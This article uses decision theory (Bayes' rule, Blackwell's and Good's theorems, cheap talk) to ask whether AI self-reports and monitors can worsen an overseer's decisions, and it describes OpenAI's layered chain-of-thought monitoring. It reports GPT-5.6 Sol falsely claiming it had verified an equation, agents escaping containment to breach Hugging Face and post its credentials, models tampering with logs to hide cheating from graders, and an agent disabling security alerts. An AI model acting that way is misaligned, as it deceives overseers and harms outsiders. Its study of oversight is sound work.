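# Can information from an AI's self-reports or monitors make an overseer's decisions worse?

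## The overseer, the self-report and the monitor

Human oversight of artificial intelligence leaves certain decisions about an AI system or its work to people, such as whether to ship code the system wrote or let a training run continue. The person or body that makes such a decision is the overseer. Overseers can rarely check everything themselves, so they often rely on two other sources of information. One is the system's self-reports, which are statements about its own conduct, knowledge, abilities or aims. The system may make these statements when asked, for example, what it did or how sure it is, or it may volunteer them. The other source is a monitor, a separate process that reads the system's actions, written reasoning or internal states and outputs a flag or a score.

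According to a theorem, an overseer who reasons perfectly and gets information without using any resources must decide at least as well with self-reports and monitors as without them. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, cites earlier findings that information from AI systems can mislead some users and aggravate automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output. Both claims can be true because "information" and "worse" can each mean several things.

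### The two sources in practice

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. A model's final output sometimes looks correct even though the model took a shortcut, so an overseer who reads only the output won't know about it. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper on an alternative technique, the model writes its confession separately, after the main answer, and training rewards the confession's honesty independently of the answer's score on the task. If admitting a shortcut lowered the model's score, training would teach it not to admit shortcuts.

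Most self-reports are less formal than this, such as a line in a draft or a summary at the end of a coding session. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model family released in July 2026, describes a case involving the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol edited an internal research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. When the user challenged this, Sol found that the script assigned the known target value and that the integral had never produced the result. A colleague reading the word "verified" in the draft would have been reading a false self-report.

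In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, announced a large expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring. A chain of thought is the text that a model writes while it works on a task, before it gives its answer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes it as a kind of "thinking aloud" about what the model is trying to do and how. The monitors check this text and the model's actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and similar conduct. OpenAI says it aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools, meaning software through which it can act, such as a browser or a command line.

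By late October OpenAI had arranged its monitors in four layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first consists of activation probes, lightweight classifiers that read patterns in a model's internal activity and aim to catch as much as possible, even if that means some false alarms. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent investigates whatever the reviewer flags. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that, for sensitive workloads, a last automated step compares the transcript with network logs before it alerts a person.

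The last step in this chain is a decision. Under the rule in the August report, OpenAI expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

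But an alert may not change the overseer's decision, in which case it can't make that decision better or worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, about agents using an improvised message board, and that the evaluation continued.

### The release example

Suppose an AI system gives an overseer a finished piece of work, such as a software update, and she must either release it or hold it back. The work has a 20% chance of being faulty. Releasing sound work is worth 10 to her, releasing faulty work is worth −50, and holding the work back is worth 0 in either case. These numbers are invented, and the calculations based on them are only illustrative.

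| | Sound work (80%) | Faulty work (20%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. This is the average amount the overseer would earn per piece if she faced the same choice many times. For releasing, it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = 8 − 10 = −2. An overseer with no further information should therefore hold the work and take 0, even though four pieces in five are fine, because one faulty release loses as much as five sound ones gain.

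With perfect information, she releases the sound 80% of the work and holds the rest, which earns her an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 per piece. No source of information about the work can therefore be worth more than 8 per piece to her. When her information is imperfect, her choice depends on *p*, the probability that a piece is faulty. Releasing it earns 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is below one sixth, or about 16.7%. She starts at 20%, slightly above that threshold.

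*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives a fuller mathematical model than the release example. In the paper's model, the AI observes a fact about the situation that is hidden from the human, and only the human knows what she values. In each round the AI either acts at once, in which case she cannot override it, or asks, in which case she chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. The release example leaves out the AI's uncertainty about her values and gives her the final decision on every piece of work. She still does not know whether the work is sound, and self-reports and monitors are meant to help her find out.

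### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The 20% is the overseer's prior, the probability she assigns before she sees any signal. A signal is anything she observes whose probability depends on the facts she cares about, such as a monitor's flag. Her posterior is the probability she assigns after seeing the signal. She can use Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, to get from the prior to the posterior.

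Take a monitor that flags 90% of faulty work and 10% of sound work. The first figure is its detection rate, the second its false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 pieces, 200 are faulty and the monitor flags 180 of them. The other 800 are sound and it flags 80 of those. That makes 260 flags, of which 180 are correct, so the posterior after a flag is 180/260, or about 69%. In symbols:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty})\,P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty})\,P(\text{faulty}) + P(\text{flag} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

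The vertical bar means "given". The overseer needs the chance of a fault given a flag. First-time readers often expect this to be 90%, but that is the chance of a flag given a fault. The two differ because sound work is four times as common as faulty work, so flagging even a small share of it produces many false alarms.

The absence of a flag is also informative, since only 20 of the 740 unflagged pieces, or 2.7%, are faulty. This is far below the one-sixth threshold, so she releases unflagged work and holds flagged work. Over the 1,000 pieces she gains 720 × 10 and loses 20 × 50, for a net gain of 6,200, or 6.2 per piece, compared with 0 without the monitor.

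The same calculation is quicker with odds. Her prior odds of a fault are 1 to 4. A flag is nine times as likely from faulty work as from sound work, so she multiplies by nine and gets 9 to 4, which is again 69%. Everything she can learn from an observation is in that multiplier. If faulty and sound work produce the observation equally often, the multiplier is one and her odds don't change. For example, if a system declares all its work sound, her probability of a fault stays at 20%.

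### Four meanings of "worse"

A single bad outcome is weak evidence that a source of information made a decision worse, though people who say it did may have only the outcome in mind. One in 37 of the unflagged pieces the overseer releases turns out to be faulty, and she loses 50 each time. Releasing them is still a good decision, because unflagged work earns about 8.4 per piece on average. A bad decision can also turn out well. If she released everything without looking, four releases in five would go well, but she would lose 2 per piece on average.

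A lower expected payoff is more serious. Suppose the system calls all its work sound and the overseer believes it. She now releases everything and earns −2 on average, whereas without the statement she would have held the work and earned 0. She is worse off because she treats an uninformative statement as informative, not because of bad luck, and her losses will add up for as long as she does so.

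A monitor can also make an overseer's decisions worse by giving her less reason to inspect. Suppose she can inspect any piece infallibly, but each inspection lowers her net payoff by 4. With no monitor, she inspects everything. Her gross payoff, the value of the final decisions alone, is 8, and her net payoff, after subtracting 4 for inspection, is 4. With the monitor described above, inspecting a flagged piece would add about 3.1 to her gross payoff on average, and inspecting an unflagged one about 1.4. Both are less than 4, so she relies on the monitor and inspects nothing, which gives her a gross and net payoff of 6.2. Her decisions are worse, since 20 faulty pieces per 1,000 now get out where none did before, but she is better off. Whether to call this harm depends on whose interests count.

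In the last meaning of "worse", the harm falls on other people, whom the overseer's payoffs may leave out. No faulty work reached anyone when she held everything, but with the monitor, 2% of all pieces are faulty and go out. If each of those also causes outsiders a loss of more than 310, and sound releases bring them no benefit, their average loss per piece exceeds her gain of 6.2. In the July incident, part of the damage fell on an outsider, Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluations. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents posted Hugging Face's live production credentials to a shared message board.

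Whichever meaning is used, the comparison is between an overseer with the source and the same overseer without it. Her prior, payoffs and options are the same in both cases, and without the source she does whatever she would have done in its absence, including her own inspections. A source can be imperfect without making anything worse, so the monitor in the example isn't harmful merely because it yields 6.2 where perfect information yields 8. Similarly, someone should perhaps have acted on the alert of 27 June, but as far as the decision to continue the evaluation goes, OpenAI was no worse off than if the tool had sent no alert.

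### Not knowing and not saying

A report can be uninformative because the reporter does not know the relevant fact, or because it knows and does not say. The first reason is easy to overlook because a false report can look like deceit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that was told not to send Slack messages (Slack is a workplace chat service) and disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications. If asked, such an agent could sincerely say that it had followed its instructions. A system that has overlooked a bug in its own code could likewise sincerely report that the code works. However, *Split Personality Training* points to experiments in which models had privileged access to some facts about themselves.

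GPT-5.6 Sol's "verified" belongs to the other kind, since by OpenAI's account the model knew that it had verified nothing. The overseer sees the same word in either case, and if it appears equally often on sound and faulty work, then by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change her estimate of whether the work is sound. The difference between the two kinds matters when she tries to improve the report, because rewarding honesty can help only if the system is withholding something it knows.

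Monitors can fail in the first way, and OpenAI concedes that its own may miss misbehaviour. They can also fail in the second way, though indirectly, because a chain-of-thought monitor depends on what the system writes down. In the training and evaluation runs that OpenAI reviewed after the Hugging Face incident, models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. The models were highly explicit about these attempts in their chains of thought, and OpenAI observed none that altered the logs its monitors read. The models targeted the automated graders, whose scores determined their reward, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers.

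## Informativeness and the theorem that free information does not hurt

In the release example, a monitor raised the overseer's average payoff from 0 to 6.2. Even a very bad monitor would not leave her worse off on average than having none, provided that it is free and she uses its output properly. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. By then the mathematician David Blackwell had settled the more general question of when one source of information is better than another for everyone who might use it. His theorem gives an exact meaning to "more informative", and Good's result follows from it.

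### Garbling

A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% leaves 760 of 1,000 pieces of work unflagged, of which 720 are sound and 40 are faulty. The overseer releases the 760 unflagged pieces and holds the rest. She gains 7,200 from the sound pieces and loses 2,000 on the faulty ones, for a net gain of 5,200, or 5.2 for each of the 1,000 pieces.

Now suppose that a software bug replaces a random half of the monitor's outputs with coin flips, and she can't tell which ones. The monitor then flags 65% of faulty work (half of 80% plus half of 50%) and 30% of sound work. It leaves 560 sound and 70 faulty pieces unflagged. Releasing those earns her 5,600 − 3,500 = 2,100, or 2.1 per piece.

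The damaged monitor is a garbling of the intact one. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise that does not depend on the facts. The coin flips qualify because they come up "flag" equally often for sound and for faulty work. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes the definition with matrices. A signal becomes a table with one row for each state of the world and one column for each output, and every row sums to 1. Signal *P* is a garbling of signal *Q* if *QM* = *P* for some table *M* that has no negative entries and whose rows also sum to 1. Here the rows stand for faulty and sound work and the columns for "flag" and "no flag":

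$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.65&0.35\\0.30&0.70\end{pmatrix}$$

The middle table describes the bug, which replaces half the outputs with coin flips. Half of those flips match the outputs they replace, so an output stays the same 75% of the time.

A garbling need not be random. If a monitor computes a score and raises a flag whenever the score passes a threshold, the flag is a garbling of the score, because anyone who has the score can work out the flag. A summary of a chain of thought is a garbling of the full text, as long as its writer has no other information about the work. Every signal is a garbling of one that fully reveals the facts. A report that calls all work sound is a garbling of every signal, because anyone can produce it while ignoring the signal.

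### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell set out his approach in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and extended the result to signals with infinitely many possible outputs in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Let *X* and *Y* be two signals about the same facts. By Blackwell's theorem, *Y* is a garbling of *X* exactly when *X* is worth at least as much as *Y* to every decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises her expected payoff, whatever her prior, options and payoffs. Blackwell then calls *X* more informative than *Y*.

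A garbling can't be worth more than the original, because someone who has *X* can add the noise herself. She can look at the output of *X*, use dice to turn it into an output of *Y*, and do whatever she would have done on seeing *Y*. An overseer with the intact monitor could randomize half its outputs with coin flips and earn 2.1, but she earns 5.2 by using the outputs as they are.

The converse is harder to prove, because it requires finding a decision maker who does better with *Y* whenever *Y* is not a garbling of *X*. Liang's proof, which follows one by the economist Henrique de Oliveira, looks at the patterns of behaviour that a signal makes possible. A pattern gives the probability of each action in each state of the world. With the intact monitor, for example, the overseer can hold 80% of faulty work and 10% of sound work by holding whatever it flags. A person with *Y* can also choose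 to copy out its output as her action. If a person with *X* could match every pattern that *Y* allows, she could match this one, and her rule for turning outputs of *X* into outputs of *Y* would be a garbling. So if *Y* is not a garbling of *X*, *Y* allows some pattern that *X* does not.

The last step is to find payoffs that make this pattern worth having. The patterns that *X* allows form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set, because the decision maker can toss a coin to decide which to follow. The pattern that *Y* allows lies outside this set, so a straight line (or, in higher dimensions, a flat surface) can separate it from the whole set. The slope of the line determines the penalty for each kind of error relative to the others. A decision maker who faces those penalties does better with the pattern that *Y* allows than with anything she could do with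 *X*.

Liang also gives the theorem in terms of posteriors. With the intact monitor, the overseer's probability of a fault moves from 20% to 67% after a flag and to 5% after no flag. With the damaged one, it moves only to 35% or 11%. Weighted by how often each output occurs, both pairs average 20%. A more informative signal spreads the posteriors further apart around the same average. The spread helps her because the graph of her best payoff against the probability of a fault, *p*, is convex, which means that the average height of two points on it is never below its height at their average position. She can earn 10 − 60*p* by releasing or 0 by holding, so the graph slopes down until *p* reaches one sixth and is flat from there on.

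### Monitors that nobody can rank for everyone

Blackwell's order is partial, meaning that for many pairs of signals neither is a garbling of the other. One such pair is the intact monitor from above, called the selective monitor here, and a sensitive monitor that flags 99% of faulty work but also 40% of sound work. Out of 1,000 pieces, the sensitive monitor leaves 480 sound and 2 faulty ones unflagged, which makes it worth 4.7 per piece, compared with 5.2 for the selective monitor. With the sensitive monitor, the overseer gains 1,900 by avoiding 38 more faulty releases but loses 2,400 by holding 240 more sound pieces.

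If releasing faulty work costs 500 instead of 50, the order reverses.

| Cost of releasing faulty work | Selective monitor (80% detection, 10% false alarms) | Sensitive monitor (99% detection, 40% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 0 | 3.8 |

With the sensitive monitor, she now gains 4,800 and loses 1,000 over the 1,000 pieces. If she released the pieces that the selective monitor passes, she would gain 7,200 but lose 20,000 on the 40 faulty ones, so she holds everything and that monitor is worth nothing to her. The two monitors are worth the same when she loses about 63 on each faulty release.

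Blackwell showed that when the facts have only two possible states, as here, we can compare monitors by their rates of false alarms and missed detections alone. An overseer could try to imitate the sensitive monitor by flagging at random a third of the work that the selective one leaves alone. This would raise false alarms to 40%, matching the sensitive monitor, but detection would rise only to about 87%, still below the sensitive monitor's rate. Imitating the selective monitor by randomly ignoring three in four of the sensitive monitor's flags would cut false alarms to 10%, but detection would fall to about 25%. Neither monitor is a garbling of the other, so by the theorem each is more useful than the other to some decision-maker.

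No single measure of quality can therefore rank monitors for all overseers. The selective monitor classifies 88% of pieces correctly and the sensitive one 68%, but accuracy gives missed faults and false alarms equal weight. The selective monitor also ranks higher by the variance of the posteriors, but Liang points out that variance ranks every pair of signals, so it cannot match an order that leaves many pairs unranked.

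The overseer can avoid choosing between the two monitors if they are really one program that scores each piece low, medium or high, with the selective version flagging only high scores and the sensitive version flagging medium ones too. If she sees the score itself, she can decide what to do about the 278 medium pieces per 1,000, of which 38 (13.7%) are faulty. She releases them when a faulty release costs 50 and holds them when it costs 500. She earns 5.2 in the first case and 3.8 in the second, as much as with the better version each time. She therefore has a reason to ask for scores instead of flags if she doesn't trust the engineers to know what mistakes cost her.

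A less informative monitor may still be worth adding to a better one. Liang notes that the definition of garbling compares how two signals relate to the facts but does not specify how they relate to each other. If the damaged monitor's outputs are derived from the intact one's, an overseer who has the intact monitor learns nothing more from them. But a separately built monitor might have the same error rates of 65% and 30% and make its mistakes independently. Its output would then change her posterior, for instance from 5% to 11% when it flags a piece that the selective monitor passed. In the release example this has no value, because 11% is still below one sixth and she releases the piece anyway. With a second selective monitor whose mistakes were independent, she would release only pieces that both monitors passed, and her payoff would rise from 5.2 to about 6.1.

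### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells it with Ayer's example of a bet on a horse named Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and a different probability given that fact and many others about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct relative to their own evidence, so it is hard to explain why anyone should prefer to bet using the one based on more evidence. Good's explanation was that a person who does so can expect to earn at least as much as they would using the other.

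Others had the idea before Good. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem. Torsell shows that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931. L. J. Savage, whose decision theory Good used, proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

The proof takes a few lines. For each output *k* of the signal and each action *j*, let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the probability of *k* multiplied by the expected payoff of *j* given *k*. For the selective monitor, with a faulty release costing 50 again, the values are:

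| | Release | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | −7.2 | 0 |
| No flag | 5.2 | 0 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

Without the monitor the overseer has to pick one column and take its total, so the best she can do is 0. With the monitor she can pick the larger entry in each row separately, which gives her 0 + 5.2 = 5.2. Choosing row by row can never give less than the best single column:

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

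An overseer who sees a signal can still ignore it, so her best plan with the signal is at least as good as her best plan without it. The two plans are equally good only when one action is best whatever the output, as with the selective monitor when a faulty release results in a loss of 500. The result also follows from Blackwell's theorem, because an uninformative signal is a garbling of every signal.

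Good's theorem holds in expectation, so single reports may still mislead her. With the selective monitor, she releases 40 faulty pieces in 1,000 that she would otherwise have held. The theorem guarantees only that her gains on other pieces at least make up for such losses on average.

The expectation also depends on her own probabilities. Suppose an outside auditor thinks 60% of the work is faulty, while she thinks 20% is. By his figures, unflagged work is sound in 36% of all cases and faulty in 12%, so he expects the monitor to leave her worse off by 2.4 per piece, because it leads her to release work she would otherwise have held. He can accept Good's theorem and still think she would do better without the monitor, since the theorem implies only that she can't think so herself.

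Real evidence is rarely as clear as a flag. A person who reads a long chain of thought may feel that something is off without being able to say what she saw. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to observations that make a claim more or less likely without settling it. Skyrms shows that the result requires almost no assumptions about the observation itself. The overseer only needs to trust her future opinion. For example, on the supposition that she will later put the probability of a fault at 10%, her present probability must also be 10%. Suppose she expects that reading the text will leave her at 10% three times in four and at 50% otherwise. She then releases only in the 10% cases, where each release earns 4 on average, so she can expect 3 per piece, even though she may never be able to explain her impression.

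Ayer asked about evidence a person already has, whereas Good's proof is about gathering more. According to Torsell, Good replied that consulting one's own records is itself an observation, so his proof also applies to consulting them when this takes negligible time or effort. By this argument, the overseer should read an alert already in her logs if she can do so with almost no time or effort.

### What the theorem assumes

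For an overseer, the result depends on four assumptions:

1. She updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and she knows in advance that she will.
2. She knows how the source produces its signal, and therefore how often each output comes from faulty and from sound work.
3. The signal costs her nothing, and she doesn't give up any check of her own because of it.
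4. Nobody behaves differently because she sees it, and the act of looking leaves the facts as they were.

Skyrms illustrates the first assumption with a prisoner who expects her captor to put a worm in her brain that will make her believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals. She would be right to refuse the experiment. A compulsive loser, who updates correctly but then picks the worst action available, would also be right to refuse. Skyrms illustrates the last assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it to check that it works, which uses it up.

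An overseer who overestimates a monitor's reliability breaks the second assumption, and one who stops inspecting because she has a monitor breaks the third. The fourth fails if an AI system changes its behavior when it learns that someone is reading its reasoning. In these cases, information can do harm even if the overseer reasons perfectly from her beliefs.

Even the first assumption is open to dispute, partly because decision theories disagree about what an expected payoff is. In Savage's theory, the overseer weights an act's outcomes by the probability of each state of the world, and these probabilities don't depend on which act she takes. In evidential decision theory, she weights them by the probability of each state given that she takes the act, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem then fails. In his example, a form of Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box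 only if the predictor expected the player to take that box and leave behind a visible $1,000. An evidential player who can't see inside takes only the closed box, since doing so is good evidence that it contains the million. She would turn down a free look inside, because after looking she would take both the box and the $1,000 whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the box is empty.

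### Overseers who avoid risk

Some people will accept a lower expected payoff to avoid a bad worst case. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, illustrate this with a lottery of 100 tickets, adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. A player can have $1,000 for certain, or a ticket that pays nothing if it is number 1, $2,000 if it is number 2 to 11, and $1,000 otherwise. Many people take the certain $1,000. But if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many prefer the 10% chance of $2,000 to the 11% chance of $1,000. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so they can't affect which option has the higher expected payoff. Someone who maximises expected payoff therefore can't have both preferences, however she values money.

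The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which both preferences are rational. It starts from the worst outcome of an act and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. For payoffs *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ ≤ … ≤ *u*ₙ, the risk-weighted utility is

$$u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{payoff}\geq u_i)\big)\,(u_i-u_{i-1})$$

If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is the ordinary expected payoff. Campbell-Moore and Salow mostly use *r*(*x*) = *x*², which gives improvements less weight. With this choice, the value of a gamble is the average payoff from the worse of two independent tries.

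An overseer who follows this rule may refuse a free monitor. Suppose the monitor detects 85% of faulty work and flags 50% of sound work. If she releases what it passes, she has a 3% chance of losing 50, a 57% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of gaining 10. The expected payoff is 2.5, so an overseer who maximizes expected payoff would accept the monitor, consistent with Good's theorem. The risk-weighted utility is −50 + 0.97² × 50 + 0.4² × 10, or about −1.4, whereas holding everything gives her 0. Before she sees the monitor's result, she therefore prefers to hold the work whatever the result is. But once she sees that the monitor has passed a piece, the chance that the piece is sound is 93%, and releasing it has a risk-weighted utility of −50 + 0.93² × 60, or about 1.9, so she will release it. She refuses the monitor because she can foresee this.

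In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak accepts refusals of this kind. Evidence that can change a decision may change it for the worse, and the gains from evidence that points the right way do not always make up for that risk for someone who cares especially about bad outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a proof by the economist Peter Wakker that every theory that permits choices like those in the ticket lottery, not just Buchak's, must give up Good's conclusion. They also argue that if risk-avoidance is rational at all, avoiding evidence can be the right thing to do even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

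Critics can instead count this refusal as a reason to reject the theory. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued on other grounds that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that their arguments fail. One can also keep the theory and change the account of how people carry out plans. If the overseer can commit beforehand to holding the work whatever the monitor shows, looking can't hurt her. Campbell-Moore and Salow concede that this rescues Good's conclusion, though "somewhat trivially", since she gains nothing from a monitor she has resolved to ignore.

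For routine oversight, the problem mostly disappears when she considers many decisions together. Over 1,000 pieces with independent faults, the same monitor gives her 2,500 on average, and the total is usually close to that. The risk-weighted utility of the whole run is about 2,300, so she wants the monitor after all. Her refusal is harder to dismiss when she has only one decision to make, such as whether to release a powerful system, or when one hidden defect would make all the pieces faulty at once.

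### Overseers without exact probabilities

The first assumption also requires the overseer to have a definite probability for everything that matters. If she has no idea how likely something is, it may be more honest to give a range. Many philosophers and statisticians represent such beliefs by a set of probabilities, each updated by Bayes' rule. New evidence can then make her less certain whichever way it turns out. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993).

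Suppose a monitor detects faults perfectly and prints 1 or 0 for each piece, but the overseer doesn't know which digit means "faulty". She knows only that the probability that 1 means "faulty" is between 10% and 90%. Her prior for a fault is exactly 20%, as before. If the monitor prints 1, Bayes' rule gives a 69% chance of a fault when she uses 90%, and 2.7% when she uses 10%. If it prints 0, the two results swap and the range is the same. So she knows before she looks that her exact 20% will become a range from 2.7% to 69%.

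Whether this harms her depends on how she decides when she has a range of probabilities. Suppose she loses 30 on each faulty release. Without the monitor, she releases everything and earns an average of 8 − 6 = 2 per piece. One cautious rule for ranges is to take the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Once she has seen a digit, the expected payoff from releasing runs from −17.7 to 8.9 across her range, while holding gives her 0 for certain. So under this rule she holds whichever digit she sees, and earns nothing. Under every probability in her set, looking at the free signal lowers her expected payoff by 2 per piece.

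An orthodox Bayesian would object to the range and say that an overseer with no reason to favour either reading of the digit should assign 50% to each. The probability of a fault then stays at 20%, she goes on releasing, and the monitor does no harm. Defenders of ranges answer that assigning 50% implies more knowledge than she has. Some keep the range but drop the cautious rule, and permit any action that is best under at least one probability in the set. After seeing the digit, she may then either release or hold, so the loss is no longer forced on her but is still possible. She could also commit in advance to releasing regardless of what the monitor prints, which earns 2 under every probability in her set.

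In practice she would probably try to find out what the digits mean. She could do this with a single test on a piece she knows is faulty, and from then on she would earn 8 per piece instead of 2.

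## Self-reports that cannot be checked

Good's theorem requires the overseer to know how often each output comes from faulty and from sound work. She can try to measure this for a monitor on test cases, but it is harder to measure for a self-report, because the rate at which an AI system calls faulty work sound may depend on what it gains by doing so. Economists, who met the same problem with human advisers, call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, commits nobody to anything and cannot be verified. A line such as "all tests pass" is cheap talk if the overseer cannot find out whether any tests ran.

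Below, an AI "gains" from a decision if training has rewarded it for such decisions, or if it has an aim that the decision serves. The economists' models require only that the AI sends whichever report brings it the largest gain.

### An AI that gains from every release

Suppose the AI gains whenever the overseer releases its work, whether the work is sound or faulty. If she released more often after the message "sound" than after "faulty", the AI would say "sound" about everything, and she would learn nothing from it. More messages or better wording would not help, because the AI would never send a message if another one made release more likely. So in an equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does, every message the AI sends leads to release equally often.

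In the release example, the overseer therefore never releases the work. She is willing to release it only if a message puts the probability of a fault at one sixth or less. Her posterior probabilities of a fault average 20%, so at least one message must put the probability at 20% or more, and she always holds the work after that message. Since every message leads to release equally often, she always holds the work after the other messages too. She earns 0, the same as with no report.

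The AI doesn't have to lie in such an equilibrium. Nothing it says gets the work released, so it loses nothing by admitting, say, 15% of its faults. The report then contains some information, but that information doesn't change the overseer's decision.

*Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification* (Silva, 2024) states that if a decision maker has two alternatives and her informant always prefers the same one, reports she cannot verify do not help her. Promising in advance how she will respond to each report doesn't help either, because the informant will choose the report most likely to get that alternative chosen, whatever the facts are.

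Silva notes that the overseer can gain from such a report if she has more than two alternatives. Suppose the AI submits two versions of an update, exactly one of which is faulty, and the overseer can release either version or neither. Releasing one at random would earn her 5 − 25 = −20 on average, so without a report she holds both. If the AI gains equally from the release of either version, it has no reason to lie about which one is sound, and she can release the version it names and earn 10. The report helps because they disagree only about whether to release a version, not about which one. But if the AI gained even slightly more from the release of version A, it would name A every time for as long as she acted on its word.

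### The admission rate that makes a report useful

Actual models do admit some of their faults, at rates that a later section reports. Let *h* be the share of faulty pieces that the AI admits are faulty, and suppose that it never calls a sound piece faulty. Out of 1,000 pieces it then calls 800 sound ones and 200(1 − *h*) faulty ones "sound". If the overseer releases all of these, she gains 8,000 and loses 10,000(1 − *h*), which comes to 10*h* − 2 per piece. She can also hold everything and take 0, so the value of the report to her is

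$$\max(0,\; 10h-2)$$

The report is worthless until *h* exceeds 20%. At exactly 20%, the AI calls 960 pieces sound and 160 of them, or one in six, are faulty, so she is indifferent between releasing and holding them. Above that, each additional percentage point of faults admitted raises the report's value by 0.1 per piece. The report is worth 3 per piece if the AI admits half its faults and 5.2 if it admits 72%. The selective monitor in the previous section was also worth 5.2, because it caught more faults but raised false alarms.

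The threshold depends on how much the overseer loses from a faulty release and how much of the work is faulty. If she loses 500 per faulty release, the report has no value unless the AI admits more than 92% of its faults. If she loses 50 and only 10% of the work is faulty, there is no threshold. Without the report, she would release everything and earn an average of 4 per piece, so each fault the AI admits saves her 50, and even a low admission rate has some value.

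All of this assumes that the overseer knows *h*. If she believes that the AI admits half its faults when it admits only a tenth, she releases the pieces it reports as sound and loses 1 per piece on average. An overseer who believes every report makes the extreme version of this mistake, which a later section covers.

### Partly shared aims

An overseer and an AI would often disagree only about degree. Suppose the overseer decides what share of users will receive an update in its first week. The AI knows the right share, *ω*, but she knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If she chooses the share *a*, her loss is (*a* − *ω*)² and the AI's is (*a* − *ω* − *b*)². The AI therefore prefers a share larger than *ω* by *b*, which economists call its bias. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which founded the study of cheap talk, uses these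 payoffs in the main example of its model.

If the bias is 0.05 and she accepts the AI's figure, an AI that knows the right share is 0.50 will report 0.55. If she subtracts 0.05 to correct for this, the AI has reason to report 0.60, and each further correction gives it reason to exaggerate more. Exact reports therefore can't be sustained in equilibrium, but rough ones can. The AI in effect reports only which of several intervals contains *ω*, and she chooses the midpoint of that interval.

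The lengths of the intervals follow from a condition at the boundaries. An AI that sees *ω* on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between reporting one and the other, since otherwise an AI that sees *ω* just to one side of the boundary would misreport. The share it likes best, *ω* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length ℓ₁ and the upper one ℓ₂, their midpoints are ℓ₁/2 below the boundary and ℓ₂/2 above it, so the halfway point is (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4 above the boundary. Since *ω* + *b* is *b* above the boundary, (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4 = *b*, which gives ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4*b*.

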